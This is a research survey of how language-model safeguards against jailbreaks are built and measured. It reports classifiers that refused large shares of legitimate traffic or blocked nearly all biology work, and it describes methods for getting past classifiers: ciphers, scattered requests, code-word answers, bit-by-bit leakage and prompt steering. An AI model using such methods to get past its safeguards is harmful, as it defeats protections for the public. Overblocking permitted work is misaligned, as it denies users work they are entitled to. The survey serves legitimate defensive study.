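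The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, so the researchers built a more practical version to block questions about chemical weapons and tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks. The attack success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4%. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, an increase too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. Some of the test attacks used techniques absent from the training data, but none could adapt to the classifiers' responses during the test.

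### What the public challenge found

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an announcement with the same title as the paper, describes a public challenge held in February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

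Successful strategies included encodings, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

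The public participants succeeded, unlike those in the earlier programme, although they spent fewer hours than the estimate for that programme. The instant feedback probably helped them. The prototype's very high refusal rate may also have made it harder to break, so the thousands of hours people spent failing to break it shouldn't count as evidence that a system that refuses far fewer requests is robust.

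An apparent universal jailbreak reported during the earlier programme came from a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Evaluators therefore need to attack the complete product as well as its classifiers.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around the original design. Attackers could hide a harmful request from the input classifier by scattering pieces of it through harmless text. They could also have the model answer in metaphors or code words, whose meaning the output classifier missed because it couldn't see the question.

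The researchers first replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that only about a tenth of traffic reached the exchange classifier. In the final version, a probe does this first check. It adds almost no compute because it uses numbers the model has already calculated.

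The probe also makes different mistakes from separate classifiers. Across about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, its scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. A plausible explanation is that a model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer, and this leaves traces in its internal activity even if the text looks harmless.

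The final version combines the two scores for any exchange that the probe finds suspicious:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the second classifier. This saves a lot of money but gives up some of the benefit of two layers, because the second classifier never checks an attack that keeps the probe's score low enough. However, the score that triggers the second check can be set low, because reaching it doesn't lead directly to a refusal.

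Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers try to get each version to answer eight target questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Computing cost relative to original design | Ordinary traffic refused |
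|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version refused one request in 2,000 (0.05%), and its false positive rate may be lower, because some of the refused requests may have been harmful. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their own implementation of the original design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the new architecture.

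The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Red-teamers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final version. If it had been as vulnerable as the original design, they would have found about 3.7 on average, but would still have had roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and bounty structure during testing. In the final version's favour, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

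However, bounty participants may not be the strongest attackers. They found no universal jailbreak for the version that runs a small classifier and then a large one, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, announced an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which also produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

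### The safety margin and its cost

The developer also has to decide how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. A low threshold creates a safety margin like the one Anthropic uses for Claude Fable 5.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and only requests that score above 0.7 when undisguised could do real damage. Without a margin, the developer would block everything above 0.7, and a disguise that lowers scores by 0.2 would let a dangerous request through by moving it from 0.8 to 0.6. Blocking everything above 0.4 would still catch that request. The same disguise could get another request through by moving it from 0.5 to 0.3, but that request could not do real damage.

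The margin protects only against disguises that lower the score a little. A disguise that moves a dangerous request from 0.8 to 0.1 would defeat it, and if the same disguise works across a whole subject, it is a universal jailbreak. The margin also works only if the classifier ranks requests roughly by danger, which is difficult when attackers and defenders ask for the same thing.

Cybersecurity safeguards often block harmless requests as well as attacks. Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers also block ambiguous requests, such as searching for vulnerabilities, which is routine work for people who defend software. When it restored access to Fable 5 after the suspension in June 2026, it added a classifier that blocks one reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. OpenAI made a similar trade-off with GPT-5.6 Sol,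 whose cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledges that this can disrupt harmless users' work and lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

Safeguards restricted legitimate use even more in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It believed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and the alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Dangerous biology research is hard to separate from legitimate research. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists had to isolate the toxic components of a snake venom.

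In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. If it still catches everything it should, at least 85% of the earlier diversions were false positives. People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, but the classifier still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 is unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

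Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the change. Narrowing the margin doesn't necessarily weaken the system if the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To show that the change hasn't weakened the system, Anthropic would need to publish jailbreak test results for both versions alongside the fall in false positives.

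### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, the experts broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the later one's. By the time the report came out, the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

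The improvement was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the Institute's Xander Davies says that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Even within a heavily defended subject, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" because it depends on who is attacking and which techniques they have already developed for other systems. It also measures only the time to the first success. Anyone who obtains the finished jailbreak can use it in minutes until the provider fixes the weakness. Seven hours is less than a day's work for a funded team, but the Institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. The delay therefore protects mainly against people who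 would have to develop their own.

More recent jailbreaks for cybersecurity misuse have still taken hours to develop. The Decoder reports that the Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version.

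For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The Institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of the system card. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

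These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5, because FAR.AI used fixed techniques, while the Institute's experts could develop new attacks and tested earlier versions of the safeguards. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) similarly found that fixed disguises almost never worked. It tested both models on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models vote on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses.

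Much of the recent progress has come from the safeguards around the model. Without its production classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's tests against adaptive jailbreaks. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model itself. Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better refusals could help even if the classifiers stay the same, provided that the attacks that still get past the model don't also get past the classifiers.

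### Is a jailbroken model less capable?

An attacker who gets past every layer may still receive poor answers, because a complicated disguise that hides a request from the classifiers can also make the model perform worse. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues measured it for two attacks on Claude Opus 4, using difficult four-option science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

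More capable models lose less of their capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bug bounty participants and government red teams. They used five sets of harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, in place of dangerous ones. They tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak and set of questions.

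Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% with the maximum thinking time. Much of the difference arose because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and the stronger models could read some ciphers that Haiku couldn't. The protection provided by this loss of accuracy will therefore tend to weaken as models improve.

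The loss also depends on the task. Across all five models, it averaged 21.8% on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly required recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% of its performance under a subset of the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks might therefore reduce performance on long projects more than the multiple-choice results suggest. However, Penligent reports that cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve its performance on public tests of offensive security.

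The Claude experiment probably understates the loss for many attackers. Choosing the best of ten prompting methods requires knowing the right answers, which a real attacker may not. Multiple-choice questions also hide some of the loss, because a model can get some right by guessing. Most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past current classifiers, so the average loss across them is weak evidence about the ones that can.

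Zhu and colleagues therefore also used 25 harmful biology prompts to measure how often each jailbreak got past Anthropic's deployed classifier. The classifier nearly always blocked most of the jailbreaks. One complex cipher got through 52% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%, and by 2% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. These bypass rates count every exchange the classifier didn't block, which could include some in which the model itself refused, so they are not attack success rates.

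The UK AI Security Institute likewise reports that, with its universal jailbreaks, models give forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's capability when arguing that it is safe to release, unless they have measured the reduction for that model, jailbreak and task.

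## Are larger and newer models harder to attack?

Each generation of models is more capable than the last, which could make jailbreaks harder even without new safeguards. More capable models are better at working out what a user really wants, which they need to do to refuse a disguised request. But they can also follow stranger instructions, such as requests in a cipher that a weaker model couldn't read, so more kinds of disguise work on them. Attackers can also use more capable models to help with their attacks.

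### Model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested two families of open-weight models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They turned most of the models into classifiers that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email is spam. The attacker adds a short string of tokens to the text. Success is easy to define for a classifier, because an attack works if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

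Among models without safety training, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. When the task was to detect spam, increasing the model's size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made it easier to fool. The researchers also tried to jailbreak chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had already had safety training, and found that the larger models were consistently more robust. They suspect that larger models learn more from each example in safety training.

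More recent studies of jailbreaks are also mixed. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded 70.8% of the time on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 12.6% on one with 72 billion parameters. The larger models in the study were safer mainly because they complied with fewer harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Plain harmful requests worked 11.8% of the time on the small Qwen2.5 model and 1.8% on the large one. Jailbreaks multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 18 on the small model and by 8 on the large one. Across all twelve models in the study, the factor was between about 6 and 18, with only weak evidence that it shrinks with size.

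In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models in three families were medium-sized, with 9 to 14 billion parameters. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a model that scores other models' answers, and one type of attack worked better the larger the model was. Niloy and Rahaman found that attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models (a correlation of −0.64), but with only seven models this could easily be chance. The risk-compute curves of Ehghaghi and colleagues showed that larger models take more compute to attack, but much of that is the compute needed to run them.

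### Does attack or defence gain more from extra computation?

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers adversarially over repeated rounds, generating new attacks against the current model in each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models reached the same robustness in fewer rounds than smaller ones but needed more computation.

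To compare the two sides, the researchers measured how much computation A an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after the developer has spent D on adversarial training. On a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the computation by ten, they summarised the results for each model with a straight line, which corresponds to

A = c × D^s

where s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. If s is 1, doubling the spending on defence also doubles the cost of the attack. If s is 0.5, doubling the spending on defence makes the attack only about 1.4 times as expensive, so an attacker who also doubles their spending will succeed more often than before. The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study, which means that attackers gained more from each doubling.

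For the same amount of compute used on defence, though, larger models took more compute to attack. If that continues, developers could eventually gain the advantage over attackers by making models larger as well as training them for longer. This extrapolates from small classifiers to much larger models.

A slope below 1 also doesn't mean that attacks take little compute. A developer runs adversarial training once and protects every copy of the model, while the attacker in this experiment had to search again for each text. (A universal jailbreak would let the attacker reuse one search across many texts.) However, the main result favours the defence because it tests models against the same attack they were trained to resist. Models trained to resist strings at the end of a text could often resist strings placed slightly earlier, especially if the models were large, but no size reliably resisted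 strings at the beginning.

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive and one of the paper's authors, spent most of a decade doubting that anyone would solve adversarial robustness. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about FAR.AI's leaderboard, he says that defence now seems to have the advantage when an attacker wants detailed help with something harmful over many messages, because the attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of tokens without triggering a monitor. He is more pessimistic about dual-use requests, which may show no sign of harmful intent. His argument relies on monitors around the model, which the scaling experiments didn't include.

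### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing more steps helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. They had not trained the models against these attacks.

In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem while ignoring a marked passage, which an attacker had written to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. But when the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the success rate rose at first with more reasoning, probably because the model needed some computation to produce that answer.

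Forty human red-teamers also tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. On average, they needed 11 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time when reused at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Longer reasoning made little difference when an automated attacker could reword harmful requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing any sign of harmful intent. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which counted some answers as harmful even though they no longer broke OpenAI's rules. That may be right, but the attack still worked if those answers contained what an attacker would want.

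Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same pattern in 12 open-weight models. When QwQ-32B's reasoning limit was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. The prompt had told the model to ignore such instructions, so it had a clear rule to reason about. Extra reasoning made almost no difference for harmful requests, where the rule is less clear. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra reasoning helps most if the model is already fairly robust, so it can't replace safety training.

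These benefits also depend on hiding the reasoning from the attacker. Each extra token of reasoning is another chance to reveal something harmful, so the risk grows with length, as it does with repeated attempts. Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning for unsafe text and found that one model's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Mentioning a planted instruction may do no harm if the model doesn't act on it, but a user who wants a password or a harmful recipe can take it from the reasoning even if the model refuses in its final answer.

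In a more recent test, extra reasoning helped very little against an optimised attack. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a model to write prompt injections and used it to attack GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. A single injection succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high.

### When the attacker is also a model

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when attackers improve along with their targets. They removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models and used them to attack 29 targets, testing more than 600 pairings. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. More capable models were better at attacking and generally harder to attack.

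The researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, to predict how often an attack would succeed. They first converted all percentages to log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For a typical target, their fit was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

An attacker that scores 62% on the test should therefore succeed on about 71% of requests against a target that scores 38%, 31% against a target that also scores 62%, and 7% against a target that scores 82%. If attacker and target improve together, the success rate stays the same. But a system already on the market doesn't improve, so it becomes easier to attack with each more capable open-weight model.

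Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. Later Llama models lost this advantage. Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them in general capability. But the UK AI Security Institute's experts still found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, although they also use automated tools and learn from each system they break.

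Tests of general knowledge also poorly predict how well a specially trained attacker will do. Yin and colleagues used an attacker with only 4 billion parameters, far less capable than its targets. It never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra before training, but afterwards it succeeded within ten attempts in 45.0% of test cases. It also worked on models it had never trained against, succeeding within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases on GPT-6 Luna, 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 7.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model of its family. The test cases involved simulated tools and accounts, and the attacker only had to get the agent to carry out a planted task, which is a different problem from getting weapons instructions past a classifier.

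A search method has to start again for every new case, which can take hundreds of queries, whereas a trained attacker needs many queries during training but can then write a new injection in one go. Updating the target model may not help much. After further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, one such attacker succeeded in 82.3% of cases within ten attempts, and it still succeeded in 73.9% against version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection.

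Developers can use the same approach for defence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red by having it compete against defending models. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses in its models before release, and considers it too dangerous to let anyone else use.

### Capability and robustness in released models

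In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted human attackers in a competition. More capable models did slightly better, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues found that it accounted for 83% in their experiments, after excluding the four early Llama models. Their targets covered a much wider range of ability, and the strongest targets were more capable than any of the attackers. Human competitors were probably a tougher test for the most capable models.

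Davies concludes that robustness has improved mainly because companies invested in classifiers and safety training, rather than because models became more intelligent. The variation within single models supports this, since a model can be far more robust on one subject than on another. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 resisted FAR.AI's attacks much better in biology than in chemistry. Gleave says that developers started with biology and that harmful requests are easier to separate from harmless ones there.

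DeepSeek's models show how little robustness can improve while capability rises. In early 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek R1 had failed all 50 jailbreak prompts in a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested the much more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every plain request, but three simple attacks, which took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes to carry out, each succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged. The jailbroken model was nearly as good at biology, chemistry and coding as before.

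### Three Anthropic models

Robustness can also get worse from one version to the next. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) expands the June 2026 red-team study that found fixed disguises almost useless against Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The revised study adds a newer model, Fable 5.1, and counts an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agree.

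All three models were tested with two kinds of attack on the same 7,826 harmful requests. In adaptive tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a request, reads the replies, drops the weak versions and develops the promising ones. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback. The table gives success rates for all requests and for only those where the model returned some text.

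| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, answered requests | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, answered requests | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 returned text for only 56% of the requests, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. This lower rate explains most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search. An attacker who gets no answer has still failed, so the figures for all requests are the better measure of protection. But a model that often returns nothing may also frustrate honest users, which the study did not measure because it tested only harmful requests.

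The large difference under persuasion remains among answered requests, and Franco interprets it as a real loss of robustness in Fable 5.1. However, Fable 5.1 was attacked by a newer model than the other two were. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success of both attacks by similar amounts. But it may have helped persuasion more, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, and Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success correlated most strongly with its knowledge of social science. Rerunning the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done this.

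Between versions, vulnerability also rose for some harms and fell for others. Under tree search, Fable 5.1 was about half as vulnerable as Fable 5 on child safety (5.5% compared with 10.2%). On psychological manipulation, its combined rate for the two attacks was 45.6%, the highest of any model in any subcategory. Opus 4.8 was by far the weakest on cybersecurity, at 9.2%, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1. A developer therefore can't assume that earlier test results still apply after an update, even a minor one.

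### Why two tests disagree about Fable 5

Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" and counts 620 harmful answers from Fable 5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the same model, but the two tests had different goals, used different attacks and defined success differently.

FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks, where Anthropic has concentrated its safeguards. Franco's ten categories also include insults, copyright and bad financial advice, and Fable 5's weakest subcategory was misinformation, at 21.7%. Both tests covered cybersecurity, and their results there are similar. Tree search got only four harmful answers from Fable 5 in that category, and persuasion got none.

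In Franco's study, adaptive attacks produced nearly all of Fable 5's failures, and FAR.AI excluded such attacks. Fixed disguises worked in 17 of 46,956 attempts, which is consistent with the failure of FAR.AI's fixed combinations.

The two studies differ most in what they count as success. Franco counts each harmful answer, and the attacker can write a new prompt for every request. FAR.AI counts only universal jailbreaks, and a model could give a harmful answer to one request in twenty without having a universal jailbreak. Franco's result matters more when one answer is enough to cause harm, as with a convincing piece of disinformation, while FAR.AI's matters more for a project that needs dozens of correct answers in a row.

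## Is robustness against optimised attacks possible in principle?

Layered safeguards have made attacks slower, but skilled attackers still get through. Developers may not have found the right defence yet, or it may not exist. The theorems that seem to support the second explanation each rule out something narrower than robustness, and none shows that an attacker with a limited budget must succeed.

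### Prompts that bring out a harmful component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two simpler models. One behaves badly (P₋) and has a small weight α. The other behaves well (P₊) and has the remaining weight:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

The idea comes from the training text, which includes both polite and toxic sources. Safety training lowers α but may not reduce it to zero.

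A prompt changes the weights, because some text is much more typical of one component than of the other. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s,

odds of the harmful component = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

An attacker therefore writes sentences that the harmful component would be far more likely to produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harmful component's odds start at one in a million and each sentence multiplies them by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The odds become even after ln(1,000,000) / 0.5 ≈ 27.6 sentences, so 28 are enough. Another nine raise the harmful component's share to 99%. If the model started out a thousand times safer, with odds of one in a billion, the attacker would need only 14 more sentences.

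The theorem needs each sentence to keep adding evidence however long the prompt becomes. More exactly, for text drawn from P₋, the logarithm of P₋/P₊ must grow on average by at least some fixed β per sentence. The average prompt of n sentences then gains at least βn, so at least one prompt gains that much. Wolf and colleagues show that a prompt of this length is enough:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

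Here ε sets how closely the model must end up matching the harmful component's behaviour.

Some common precautions only lengthen the attack. A fixed system prompt that encourages good behaviour adds an amount roughly proportional to its own length. If the developer samples several answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attack grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. In the example above, choosing the best of 100 would add about nine sentences. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

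### Do real models fit the mixture assumption?

The non-zero weight condition is easy to accept, because a language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, however tiny, so no text is strictly impossible. The other conditions are much more demanding. The harmful component has to keep behaving badly after every possible prompt, which rules out a bad tendency that fades after a few sentences, and it has to remain distinguishable from the well-behaved component at any length.

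Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Llama 2, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned to express the bad side of traits such as agreeableness. They then prompted the original model with text sampled from the copy. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, roughly as the formula predicted, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

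Wolf and colleagues estimated starting odds of between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion for this family of models. The attacks were still short, because each sentence multiplied the odds by at least e^5, or about 150. The estimated β was five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the same model before safety training. They conjecture that safety training might make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out.

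The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that the assumption holds. Fine-tuning made the stand-in distinct from the original, which isn't evidence that the original contains a component that stays distinct at every length. The behaviours tested were also opinions and manners, and the theorem guarantees only that the next sentence is bad. Instructions for a weapon have to be correct over many pages, and no prompt can bring out knowledge that the model doesn't have. Filtering the training data is therefore a possible way around the theorem, because the goal is a weight of zero.

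The theorem also covers only the model. A prompt made of 28 sentences of openly bad behaviour would be easy for an input classifier to detect.

### Filters that judge meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filters also have limits. A filter can find banned words by comparing strings, but to judge meaning it may have to work out what a computer program will do. This problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

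No filter can always determine whether a program will delete a user's files. Given any program Q that deletes nothing, we can write a new program that runs Q and then deletes the files. The new program deletes them exactly when Q finishes, so a filter that always judged such programs correctly could determine whether any given Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Rice's theorem extends the argument to every non-trivial question about how programs behave. Language models read and write programs, so their filters face the same limit.

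In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a model can produce any finite string, a perfect filter, one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, can exist if and only if the rule it enforces is decidable. The rule must be decidable because a perfect filter would itself be an algorithm for deciding it. If the rule is undecidable, any filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

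Amer and colleagues point out that these theorems don't strictly apply to deployed chatbots, whose answers have a maximum length. The number of possible answers is therefore finite, and an enormous list could in principle label each one correctly. Amer and colleagues also show that errors can be very rare in ordinary use. A filter could pass a long list of common, harmless outputs and block everything else, which would stop every forbidden output and rarely affect ordinary users.

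But attackers don't send ordinary requests. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, the attacker succeeds 1% of the time, and each success causes $10 million in damage. By the paper's formula, the expected loss is at least $10 per use, however accurate the filter is on everyone else's requests.

Some rules, such as a ban on listed phrases, can be enforced perfectly even without a limit on length. A ban on specified actions can be too, provided that a monitor observes every action before it takes effect and can stop it. Amer and colleagues also have a theorem about harmful instructions, but it assumes a recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, so it doesn't apply directly to a person following a recipe.

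Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem does cover answers of limited length. They assume the model can write its answer in any code the user describes, and that the user can decode it. Any innocent-looking answer might then encode a harmful one. A filter that checks only the answer can't rule this out, so it has to block everything or nothing.

The proof allows any code, which limits its practical importance. It even allows a codebook in which "good morning" stands for a complete recipe, but someone who owns that codebook already has the recipe. A real attacker needs a general method such as a cipher, and usually has to explain it in the prompt. Anthropic's newer classifiers read the prompt and the answer together and also use the model's internal activity. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover either of these methods.

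### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

Even a filter that judges every answer correctly can fail, because a user can combine harmless answers into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its functions also appear in ordinary software, so a user could request them in separate conversations and then assemble the program.

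In the most extreme version, the filter permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". The attacker asks the model to compose a forbidden text without showing it, and then asks for one binary digit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight digits each, takes 8,000 questions. By this argument, any output filter that permits more than one answer can eventually leak anything. But the attack works only if the model answers such questions accurately, which refusal training or an input filter might prevent.

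Mosaic attacks also require the attacker to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. Someone could build a recipe from the letters of the alphabet only if they already knew the recipe. In cases between ransomware and the alphabet, how much capability the attacker gains depends on how much of the difficulty lies in obtaining the parts and how much in assembling them. Glukhov and colleagues say that this needs to be assessed case by case.

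### Filters weaker than the model they protect

Filters are usually smaller than the model they protect, because running an equally large model on every request would be expensive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show how an attacker could exploit this difference. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they construct a model and a way of writing harmful prompts that any filter much faster than the model would fail to tell apart from the innocent ones.

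The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many processors working at once. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. Here n is the product of two large primes, p and q, which only the maker knows. The solver apparently must do the t squarings one after another. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

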